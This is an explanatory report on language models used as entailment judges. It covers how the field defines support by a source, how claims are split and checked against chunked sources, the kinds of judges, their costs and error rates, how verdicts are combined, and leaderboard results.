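# Language models as entailment judges: grading whether a response is supported by its source, and what the judges' errors do

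## What it means for a source to support a response

Much of what language models write should be supported by another text. For example, a summary should follow from the article, and a search assistant's answer should follow from the pages it cites. An entailment judge is a model that checks whether a source supports a claim. The source may be an article, a retrieved passage or a cited page, and the claim is one checkable statement from the response. The judge reads both and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use these verdicts to rank systems, withhold doubtful answers and train new models, so a judge's mistakes can affect all of these.

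A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source alone would conclude that the claim holds. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), a comparison of automatic checkers, includes a simple example of an unsupported claim. A news text reports that the American activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, but a summary of it gives her age as 87. A reader of the news text can reject the summary without knowing anything else about Schlafly.

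### Entailed, neutral, contradicted

The task of judging whether a source supports a response comes from natural language inference (NLI), an older problem in language processing. An NLI system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is "entailed" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradicted" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open.

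*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (entailed), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradicted). Entailment may not hold in reverse. That there are animals outdoors doesn't entail that two dogs are running through a field, since the animals could be cows.

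To check a response, researchers use the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The NLI model's probability for "entailed" then serves as a support score. The fit is imperfect, partly because premises in the caption collection averaged 14 words, while a source can run to many pages. NLI-based checkers also have trouble with conversation. Honovich and colleagues found that they marked chatbot replies as inconsistent, probably because the replies included personal remarks that make no factual claim.

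Most benchmarks merge "neutral" and "contradicted" into a single label, "unsupported". One reason is that a developer who filters answers wants to stop invented details as well as reversed ones. Another is that existing datasets use different labels, and Honovich and colleagues could put eleven of them into one format only by reducing everything to two labels. The line between neutral and contradicted is also hard to draw consistently. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one reporting a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral otherwise. Their annotators agreed least about the neutral label. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Merging the labels removes only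 some of this disagreement, because people also disagree about whether a claim is neutral or entailed.

A label that merges contradictions with unsupported additions doesn't show how bad an error is. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled the two separately in 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. About 15% of the sentences were unfaithful to the source. Additions with no basis in the source made up 12% of all sentences, and outright contradictions, such as crediting one fighter with his opponent's title defences, were much rarer.

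### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave the most widely used definition of support, which they called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

The test needs a statement that makes sense by itself, and replies in conversation rarely do. In the running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album appeared, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator must first read this as the full statement that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release, November 1968. The annotator can work out from these dates that he was 25, so the reply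 passes.

In their human study, Rashkin and colleagues first hid the source from annotators and asked only whether the response was understandable, because annotators who can see the source tend to fill the gaps in a vague response themselves. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported *all* of the information in the response, so a single unsupported detail made the whole response fail.

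Support in this sense is looser than entailment in logic, where a text entails a statement only if the statement is true in every circumstance in which the text is true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the looser notion in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), accepting inferences that are very probable but not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal. They counted "died in 1993" as entailed, although he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

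The guidelines for a later round, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), allow a text to support a claim without stating it exactly. The claim can round a number, so "Forty eight people died" supports a claim that about 50 people were killed. It can also paraphrase, so a text about disasters that "claim the lives" of miners supports a claim about accidents causing deaths. Readers may also use background knowledge. A report of a receding glacier in Alaska supports the claim that ice is melting in the Arctic, given that the reader knows where Alaska is and why glaciers recede.

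But a response does not count as supported if background knowledge alone establishes it. One article in the NIST collection says that the novelist Orhan Pamuk's trial was expected to start on December 16. Because trial dates often slip, the article does not support the claim that he went to court that day, even though another article in the collection confirms it.

Researchers have not settled how much outside knowledge a judge may use when deciding whether a source supports a response. Ding and colleagues describe an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary in which he became the youngest winner of the Masters. A golf fan would know that these mean the same thing, but other readers would have to look it up. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document D does not entail the sentence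 s, but D together with outside knowledge E does (D ⊭ s but D ∪ E ⊨ s). About 9% of the sentences in their collection were Out-Dependent. Rashkin and colleagues admit that their generic hearer is an idealisation and that real annotators differ in background. Honovich and colleagues rule out outside knowledge altogether, which is stricter than the NIST guidelines. The same verdict on the green jacket summary can therefore count as correct on one benchmark and as an error on another.

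### Support and truth

None of these definitions requires the source to be correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of theirs and suggested measuring the quality of sources separately. A response can therefore be supported by its source but false, or true but unsupported.

A claim can be true even if its source does not support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The BBC's own one-sentence summary and a summary by an early GPT model both correctly give the year of the election as 2016, but the article does not support this because it never mentions the year.

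A source can also support a false claim. The NIST guidelines list several news sentences from 2005 that entail "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner", including one that calls him a seven-time winner. Cycling's governing body stripped him of all seven titles in 2012. A judge that accepts the claim based on a 2005 article is correct that the article supports it, but a reader who treats that verdict as a fact-check will be misinformed.

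How likely unsupported text is to be false depends on who wrote it. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the unsupported material from their best summarizer was also wrong. By the same strict standard, 77% of the BBC journalists' summaries contained something the article did not support, but the researchers presumed those summaries to be factual. Newer models seem more like the journalists. Of the GPT-5 sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, 6% were unfaithful, while 16% fell into a middle group, almost all of them claims that outside knowledge confirms.

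*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" widened from text not grounded in the input to include text that is wrong about the world. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that an annotator who marks everything absent from the reference as a hallucination may also mark correct additions. "Unsupported" is a safer word for such text because it doesn't imply that the text is false.

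### From textual entailment to prompted judges

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini wanted one generic task that would serve question answering, summarization and translation, and 17 groups entered their 2005 challenge. Datasets from those years had fewer than a thousand examples each, but a 2015 dataset built from image captions was large enough to train neural networks.

Around 2019 researchers began to apply entailment models to machine-written summaries. Falke and colleagues used them to reorder candidate summaries by correctness, and Kryscinski and colleagues trained a checker on data made for the purpose. Maynez and colleagues then asked annotators to mark the unsupported words in 2,500 summaries and compared the results with automatic scores. Entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings of faithfulness. ROUGE and BERTScore, the usual measures at the time, compare a summary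 with a reference summary, and their correlations were 0.20 or lower. Entailment scores correlated less well with truth, at 0.26. Maynez and colleagues also noted that a system can cheat by copying the first sentence of the article, which will always pass.

By 2022 there were many checkers, most of them tested on a single task. Honovich and colleagues ran twelve on eleven datasets and reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. A large NLI model reached 81.5%, and a method that generates questions from the response and looks for the answers in the source reached 80.7%. Averaging the scores of the three best checkers raised the result to 86.0%. The researchers also found labelling errors in 35 of 80 examples that all three of the best checkers had got wrong, and in 10 of 100 randomly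 chosen examples.

Since then, general-purpose language models prompted with a definition of support have largely taken over the role. In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy (defined below) of 82.5%, compared with 66.1% for the best model fine-tuned for the task. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because the prompted models received the benchmark's own definitions, and GPT-5 was one of five models whose disagreements led to human labels being reviewed again.

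### Two kinds of error

A judge can go wrong in two ways, and a small invented example shows how to count them. Suppose that people have labelled 100 claims, 80 as supported and 20 as unsupported, and that a judge gives these verdicts:

| | Verdict "supported" | Verdict "unsupported" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The **false acceptance rate** is the share of unsupported claims that the judge labels supported, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The **false rejection rate** is the share of supported claims that it labels unsupported, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The **base rate** is the true share of unsupported claims in the text, here 20%.

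Plain accuracy is 86%, only six points above what a judge would score by accepting every claim. **Balanced accuracy** corrects for this by averaging the share of supported claims kept (90%) and the share of unsupported claims caught (70%), which gives 80%. The judge that accepts everything gets 50%. **Youden's J** is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, here 0.60, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect judge. It carries the same information as balanced accuracy, which always equals (J + 1)/2.

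*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends these two measures for choosing a judge because neither depends on the base rate. In one of the paper's cases, where 8.3% of the test set were safety violations, one judge had higher plain accuracy than another (0.90 against 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81).

The base rate still matters to anyone who relies on the verdicts. In the table, 6 of the 78 accepted claims are unsupported, about 8%. If half of all claims were unsupported, a judge with the same two error rates would accept 45 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones, so a quarter of the accepted claims would be unsupported.

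A single score can also hide which error a judge makes more often. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compares two judges with equal balanced accuracy on a set of expert questions. GPT-4-turbo wrongly accepted 47% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 32% of the supported ones, while a smaller specialised model's error rates were nearly the reverse. A hospital and a search engine might well prefer different judges.

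Papers differ on which class is "positive", which makes their figures easy to misread. Godbole and Jia treat supported claims as positive, so a "false positive" in their work is an unsupported claim that the judge accepted. Honovich and colleagues treat inconsistent texts as positive, so their "false positive" is a consistent text that the checker flagged. Balanced accuracy and J are the same under both conventions, but the F1 score, a common summary of how well a classifier finds the positive class, changes. For the judge in the table, F1 is 91% with supported claims as the positive class and 67% with unsupported ones. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" mean the same thing under both conventions, so this report uses them from here on in place of each paper's own terms.

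## How a response becomes a support score

To produce a support score, a developer usually splits the response into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, finds the source or splits it into pieces, runs a judge on each claim, and combines the verdicts. Many systems skip one or more of these steps. Every step can go wrong, and some errors don't come from the judge.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small entailment judges, gives an example of a short response that needs checking. The source is an interview transcript. One speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will blame things outside their control, such as weather and labor problems. The other, Trippler, replies that both are within their control, but then concedes the point about weather: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The response is a one-sentence summary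 stating that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree.

The summary contains four claims:

1. Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
2. Some airlines argue that labor problems are beyond their control.
3. Experts disagree with the airlines about weather.
4. Experts disagree with the airlines about labor problems.

The transcript supports all of these claims except the third, because Trippler accepts the airlines' excuse about weather. A judge that reads the summary quickly and as a whole could easily miss the error.

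### Splitting the response into claims

Most developers ask a language model to split the response into "atomic" claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and defines an atomic claim as an indivisible fact that gives either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim should also be verifiable, make sense without the surrounding text, and keep enough information not to conflict with the original.

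In practice, it is hard to tell when a fact is minimal. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A splitter could leave it whole or split it into three claims, about the medal, the venue and the date. The paper also cites a comparison of splitting methods in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those.

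These differences affect scores, because many measures report the share of a response's claims that the source supports. The airline summary scores 75% when split into four claims, but 50% when split into two, one about what the airlines say and one about the experts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compares splitting methods on FActScore, a measure of this kind for biographies, and finds that the score depends on the method. A higher score doesn't mean the splitting was better.

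A splitter can also add information that the response never contained, which can unfairly lower the response's support score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* addresses this by checking every claim against the original sentence and dropping those that the sentence doesn't support. For one splitting method, this removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims on average.

Splitting a response into claims can lose information. Suppose a response says that a flight was late because of snow. A careless splitter might produce one claim that the flight was late and another that it snowed. A source could support both claims without connecting them, and the check would then miss that the causal link is unsupported.

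Recent prompts try to prevent such errors. The splitter in *TriQua* (2026) receives the user's question and the surrounding text along with the passage to split, with an instruction to extract claims only from the passage. But if the passage is only a name or a place, the splitter may use the question to turn it into a full claim. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has four steps: select the verifiable part of the sentence, make it stand alone, identify the relationships between its parts, and list the claims. The model can stop early and answer "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized", so it doesn't have to guess at a sentence it can't interpret.

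### Making each claim stand alone

The claim "Experts disagree" is of little use to a judge unless it includes what they disagree about, so the claims in the list above spell this out. *DnDScore* (2024) describes a common two-prompt method, taken from *Molecular Facts*, for adding this kind of missing context. The first prompt has a model list whatever is ambiguous in the sentence. The second includes that list and has the model rewrite the sentence to resolve the ambiguities. *DnDScore* also proposes a single prompt for splitting and rewriting together.

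A rewritten claim needs enough context to be clear, but each added detail is another thing the source might not support. If the rewriter replaces a pronoun with the wrong person's name, the judge will grade a claim the response never made.

Claims that don't stand alone are common. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 benchmarks for entailment judges. They showed a language model each claim without its source and asked whether anyone could verify it as written. About 42% of the examples failed a first filter for ambiguous or unverifiable claims. One rejected claim was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't say what "this" refers to.

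Even so, rewriting seems to make little difference once the judge has the right source. In tests for *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a judge stayed at 75.3%, and the best MiniCheck model's fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. A judge can often work out from the source what "this" refers to. *MiniCheck* still predicts that rewriting will matter when a system has to search for its source, since a search for "this is not considered overpopulation" is unlikely to find the right page.

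### Finding the source and cutting it up

For a summary, the source is the article being summarized. When a chatbot answers from memory, the grading system first has to search for documents to check the answer against. It then usually counts a claim as supported if at least one of those documents supports it. If the search misses the supporting document, the system marks the claim as unsupported, just as it would an invented one.

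Length is the next problem. Many smaller judges can read only about 512 tokens at once, where a token is a word or part of a word. Long sources cause trouble even for judges that accept them: in *TRUE*, the three best checkers all did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens. The usual solution is to cut the source into chunks, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score:

score(source, claim) = max over k of score(chunk k, claim)

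Taking the maximum makes sense because a reader needs to find the evidence only once. But it affects the judge's errors in two opposite ways.

Accepting a claim if any chunk of the source appears to support it gives the judge more chances to accept an unsupported claim. Suppose that a source has 10 chunks, that none of them supports the claim, and that the judge falsely accepts each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The judge rejects the claim on all 10 chunks with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the unsupported claim passes about 40% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, the judge would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.5% on each chunk. In practice the errors are not independent. A judge that wrongly accepts a claim based on one passage will probably do the same with a similar passage, which keeps the overall false acceptance rate below 40%, but the rate still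 grows with the number of chunks.

Chunking also makes some supported claims impossible to verify. In the George Harrison example from the previous section, the reader needs his date of birth and the album's release date to work out that he was 25. If the two dates fall in different chunks, neither chunk alone supports the claim, so even a perfect judge would reject it.

Godbole and Jia measured the net effect by running a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model that can read long documents on whole sources and then on 500-token chunks. For sources of more than 500 words, the model returned "supported" about 6% less often with chunks. It caught more unsupported claims but also wrongly rejected more supported ones. In this test, losing evidence that spans chunks reduced acceptances more than the extra chances to accept increased them.

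To check that split evidence was the cause, they counted how many of a claim's word pairs appeared in the whole source but not in the best single chunk. For claims with such a gap, chunking turned more than 10% of verdicts to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. The test covers only one judge and one chunk size, and the balance could differ for a book-length source with hundreds of chunks.

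### Classifiers trained on inference data

The oldest kind of judge still in use is a classifier trained on NLI data, whose probability for "entailed" serves as the support score. For example, the large NLI model in *TRUE* is T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters, trained further on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. The model takes the whole source and the whole response together as input.

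Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, argued that such classifiers had done badly on summaries because they had learned from pairs of single sentences and then had to read whole documents. Their solution was to score every sentence of the source against every sentence of the summary. In one of their examples, a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary give this table of entailment probabilities:

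| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column and averages the three, which gives 0.67. The 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence. When the classifier processed the whole source and summary at once, it gave the summary a probability of 0.91.

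A single wrong value can set a column's maximum, so Laban and colleagues built a second version that uses the whole column. It counts how many of the column's values fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns these counts into a score. This raised balanced accuracy on their benchmark from 72.1% to 74.4%.

How much splitting texts into sentences helped depended on the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on a general NLI dataset reached 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs, using the simpler version. When its training also included VitaminC, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia revisions, it reached 72.1% on both, so splitting no longer helped.

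### Small trained checkers

Later developers worked mostly on training data. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) point out that NLI datasets lack the kinds of inference that summarizing involves. There are several ways to find better examples.

A judge can be trained on data converted from other tasks. In *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained Align, a model with 355 million parameters, on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets covering inference, question answering, paraphrase and similarity. They rewrote every example as a pair of texts. For a multiple-choice question, the passage became the source, and the question plus a candidate answer became the claim. Align has three outputs: a probability that the source supports the claim, the three NLI labels, and a number from 0 to 1 for tasks that grade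 similarity.

Another way is to have a large model label realistic errors. Gekhman and colleagues trained five summarizers of different sizes, ran them on news articles, and had a model with 540 billion parameters label the resulting 1.4 million summaries. The smallest summarizer made the most errors, and most of its summaries were inconsistent with the article. T5-11B was then trained on these labels and ANLI, and it judged summaries better than the model that had supplied the labels.

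MiniCheck instead uses examples designed to be hard. Each starts from a human-written claim, split into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, then worked all the sentences into a document that supports the claim. GPT-4 also wrote a second document that leaves out one of the sentences, and a further check confirmed that the fact it helped support no longer followed. The two documents are nearly the same but have opposite labels, so to label both correctly a model has to check each fact by combining sentences rather than matching words. A second procedure starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time and records which facts the remaining text still supports.

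When three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples by hand, the automatic labels agreed with their final decisions on about 80%. Training still worked for the original MiniCheck models, the largest of which has 770 million parameters, using 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI. Seo and colleagues give the reverse mix for the later MiniCheck 7B, with 21,000 synthetic examples and 14,000 from ANLI. Each of these models takes a document and a claim and returns a score, and the claim normally counts as "supported" if the score is above 0.5.

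Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck 7B was weak on claims that require several steps of reasoning, and trained a model, ClearCheck, to do better. For its training examples, they had a language model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it and answer the question from a second article. They repeated this to build chains of facts. A claim based on such a chain needs all of the articles as its source, so they made unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or by changing details in the claim. ClearCheck can give its verdict directly or write out its reasoning first. The two modes were equally accurate, but a person can use the written reasoning to see where a wrong verdict came from.

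### Prompted general models

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge without special training. The developer gives the model the source, the claim and an instruction that defines support, and the model writes a verdict, often with an explanation.

The instruction can also include worked examples. Seo and colleagues wrote nine, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and gave the same nine to every model they tested. Nearly all the models improved. The best model, OpenAI's o1, rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The researchers suspect that examples help because support has many borderline cases, which are hard to cover in an instruction. This is plausible given how much the definitions in the previous section differ on background knowledge and rounding. Because examples improve scores,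 some published comparisons in which the general models had none understate how well these models can do.

### Decision models

The newest judges are the decision models of 2026, which return a probability for each answer in a fixed set and write no text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*: jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx from Perplexity and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. Clef and pplx have 27 billion parameters each.

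A request to a decision model consists of a question, with a written criterion for each possible answer, and a state, which holds the texts to judge. Liu and colleagues used two answers, H for a response that contains the error being checked for and N for one that does not. When the model judges whether a source supports a response, their criterion for H is that at least one substantive claim contradicts the source or can't reasonably be inferred from it, even if the claim might be true. The criterion for N allows paraphrases, reasonable inferences and omissions. The model returns probabilities for H and N that add up to one, so the probability of N can serve as a support score.

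The developer defines "support" in the request, as with a prompted general model, but gets back a number, as with a classifier. The number comes with no explanation.

### What a judgement costs

Some kinds of judge cost far more than others. *MiniCheck* reports what several judges cost in 2024 on a test set of about 13,000 examples. Liu and colleagues give 2026 costs for 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers and summaries with their sources. The last column divides each total by the number of judgements.

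| Judge | Test | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 13,000 examples, 2024 | $0.24 | $0.02 |
| SummaC | 13,000 examples, 2024 | $0.85 | $0.07 |
| NLI classifier, 11 billion parameters | 13,000 examples, 2024 | $7.39 | $0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 13,000 examples, 2024 | $107 | $8 |
| GPT-4 with claim splitting | 13,000 examples, 2024 | $212 | $16 |
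| pplx | 2,675 responses, 2026 | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| jev | 2,675 responses, 2026 | $0.22 | $0.08 |
| clef | 2,675 responses, 2026 | $1.09 | $0.41 |
| gpt-6-sol | 2,675 responses, 2026 | $10.97 | $4 |

The two tests used different texts, so small differences between their results mean little. In the first test, GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much as MiniCheck for similar accuracy. In the second, two years later, the general model gpt-6-sol cost about 120 times as much as pplx and took 2.0 seconds per call instead of 0.34, with about the same balanced accuracy. The smallest checkers are cheap partly because they can run on the developer's own hardware. The 2024 figures for them assume a rented processor at $0.80 an hour.

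Splitting a response into claims and checking each against several retrieved documents multiplies these costs. *MiniCheck* gives the example of 110- to 150-word biographies that each contain 26 to 41 claims. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. At the rates in the table, this costs between $1 and $1.70 per biography with GPT-4 and a fraction of a cent with MiniCheck. SummaC also multiplies the number of calls, because it scores every pair of sentences. It processed about 430 news articles a minute, averaging 33 sentences each, while an NLI classifier that read each article whole processed 6,200.

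When all the claims in a response share one source, the judge can grade them together and read the source only once. On one set of dialogue summaries, MiniCheck's developers gave GPT-4 the source and the whole summary and asked for a separate verdict on every sentence. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72 and accuracy hardly changed. Grading claims together doesn't save much when each claim has its own retrieved documents, because the judge still has to read each set.

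### Combining the verdicts

For the airline summary, a perfect judge would return three verdicts of "supported" and one of "unsupported". A developer who averages them reports 0.75, while one who requires every claim to pass reports that the summary is unsupported. The second rule follows from the definition of attribution in the previous section, under which a single unsupported detail makes the whole response fail. *CREDENCE* (2026) extends this rule to three labels. The response is refuted if any claim is refuted, uncertain if none is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and supported otherwise.

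An average can hide a small error in a long response. In one case from *TRUE*, a news text reports that police interviewed the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The response says the claims were that she worked illegally, but is otherwise correct. The question-generating checker gave the response a high score because most of the questions had the same answer in both texts.

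The all-claims rule has the opposite weakness, because a single mistake by the judge can change the result. Suppose a response has 8 claims, all supported, and the judge has a false rejection rate of 10%. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 8 claims pass is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so more than half of such responses would fail. For 90% of them to pass, the false rejection rate would have to be about 1.3%.

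The pass rate depends heavily on the number of claims. With the same judge, a flawless biography would pass 12% of the time if the splitter produced 20 claims and 3% of the time if it produced 33, which is roughly the range among the splitting methods mentioned earlier. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, but errors on one response are probably correlated because its claims share a source and a style. Correlation would raise the pass rate for flawless responses, though never above 90%, the chance that a given claim passes.

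A compromise is to allow one rejected claim. The judge in the invented example of the previous section had a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. With 8 claims and independent errors, it would give these results:

| Rule | Flawless response passes | Response with one unsupported claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 claims must pass | 43% | 14% |
| At least 7 of 8 must pass | 81% | 59% |

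If one rejection is allowed, most flawless responses pass, but so do more than half of those with an error. Which rule is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a more accurate judge would improve the results of both rules.

Laban and colleagues compared the rules on real summaries. They scored each summary sentence against its best source sentence, then combined the scores by minimum, mean or maximum. The minimum matches the all-claims rule. It also matches how people had labelled most of the summaries, since they marked a summary as inconsistent if it had even one error. But the mean did best, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, against 68.8% for the minimum and 69.1% for the maximum. The minimum probably did worse because it depends on a single score, which is often wrong.

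Published descriptions of these rules are not always reliable. Zha and colleagues write that Align finds the best chunk for each sentence of the response and then averages over the sentences, but their printed formula takes the maximum at both steps. By that formula, a response would get the top score even if only one of its sentences were supported. *CREDENCE* describes its rule as a majority vote in one paragraph and as the strict rule in another. A majority vote would label the airline summary "supported", but the strict rule would not.

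The all-claims rule magnifies false acceptances as well as false rejections. Godbole and Jia found this in summaries of interviews. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points for one summarizer, and its largest underestimate of the share of responses with an error was 29.8 points. Many flawed responses contain only one or two unsupported claims, and if the judge accepts those, the whole response passes.

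When a judge returns a score instead of a verdict, the developer also has to choose a threshold. The choice mattered a lot for older checkers. In the tests for *MiniCheck*, the trained version of SummaC lost 9.2 points of balanced accuracy when it used a fixed threshold instead of one tuned for each dataset. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model lost 0.4 points. *MiniCheck* notes that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

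### Does splitting help?

Splitting is meant to keep a judge from overlooking one bad claim among several good ones. *CREDENCE* describes a medical statement with three parts, one of which gives the direction of a change in certain neurons. The evidence contradicted that part but supported the others, and the judge accepted the whole statement. When the statement was split, the judge reached the correct verdict. Liu and colleagues, who had their judges read whole responses, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Pplx caught 96% of the responses with three or more marked errors, but only 57% of those with one.

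Direct tests of splitting are less encouraging. *MiniCheck* split claims of about a sentence into two to four facts each and required all of them to pass. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, which hardly justifies doubling the cost. Among the smaller judges, the simple version of SummaC gained 1.2 points, its trained version lost 3.3, and the largest of the original MiniCheck models lost 1.4. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight loss across several checkers and attributes it to the rule for combining verdicts. Some of the extra claims are unimportant and hard to verify, and when all of them must pass, any one can cause the judge to reject a claim that was correct as a whole. This fits the arithmetic above, where every additional claim adds another chance of a false rejection.

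Splitting a claim into parts works better when it improves the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tests this on PHEMEPlus, a dataset that can pair each part of a claim with its own evidence. Macro F1 rose by 0.06 when each part had matching evidence, but the gain was negligible when every part had the same evidence as the original claim. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers and dates, also reports a benefit from splitting, especially for claims that are partly right. It attributes the benefit to better evidence, retrieved by asking separate questions about each part of a claim.

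These results are easier to reconcile if we treat finding evidence and judging it as separate problems. Splitting a claim into smaller facts gives a search engine more precise queries. If the source is already at hand, as with a summary, splitting the summary's sentences does little to help a capable judge, although it can still show an editor which part of a sentence is wrong.

Giving one verdict on a long text, rather than one per sentence, seems risky given the whole-text score of 0.91 in the SummaC example and the single errors that pplx missed. But the judge may not need to see each sentence in isolation. GPT-4 did about as well when it read entire summaries and gave a verdict on every sentence as when it judged the sentences one at a time.

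## How often the judges are wrong

MiniCheck's developers maintain the main public comparison of entailment judges, a leaderboard. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a test that combines 11 datasets in one format. Each example has a document or set of documents, a claim, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. The claims come from summaries of news, interviews and meetings; answers by chatbots and search engines; Wikipedia articles, paired with the pages they cite; and steps in chains of reasoning.

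The test set has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, including 16,371 from RAGTruth and 358 from WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset. A judge's score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each dataset, so a WiCE claim counts on average about 46 times as much as a RAGTruth claim. Judges run without a separate threshold for each dataset.

In November 2026 decision models held the top five places. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, copied these scores (in %) from the leaderboard on 9 November and rechecked them on 15 November:

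| System | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA | RAGTruth | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 |

The five systems score within one point of each other overall, but their scores vary a lot between datasets. Where guessing would give 50%, they reach about 90% on REVEAL, which contains the reasoning steps, and about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions.

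GPT-4 scored 75.3% in the 2024 tests for *MiniCheck*, before the maintainers added RAGTruth. The top score has risen by only about four points in two years, while language models improved greatly at most other tasks. Some of the claims may be hard, but wrong labels would also hold scores down, because a judge loses points whenever it gives a correct verdict on a mislabelled claim.

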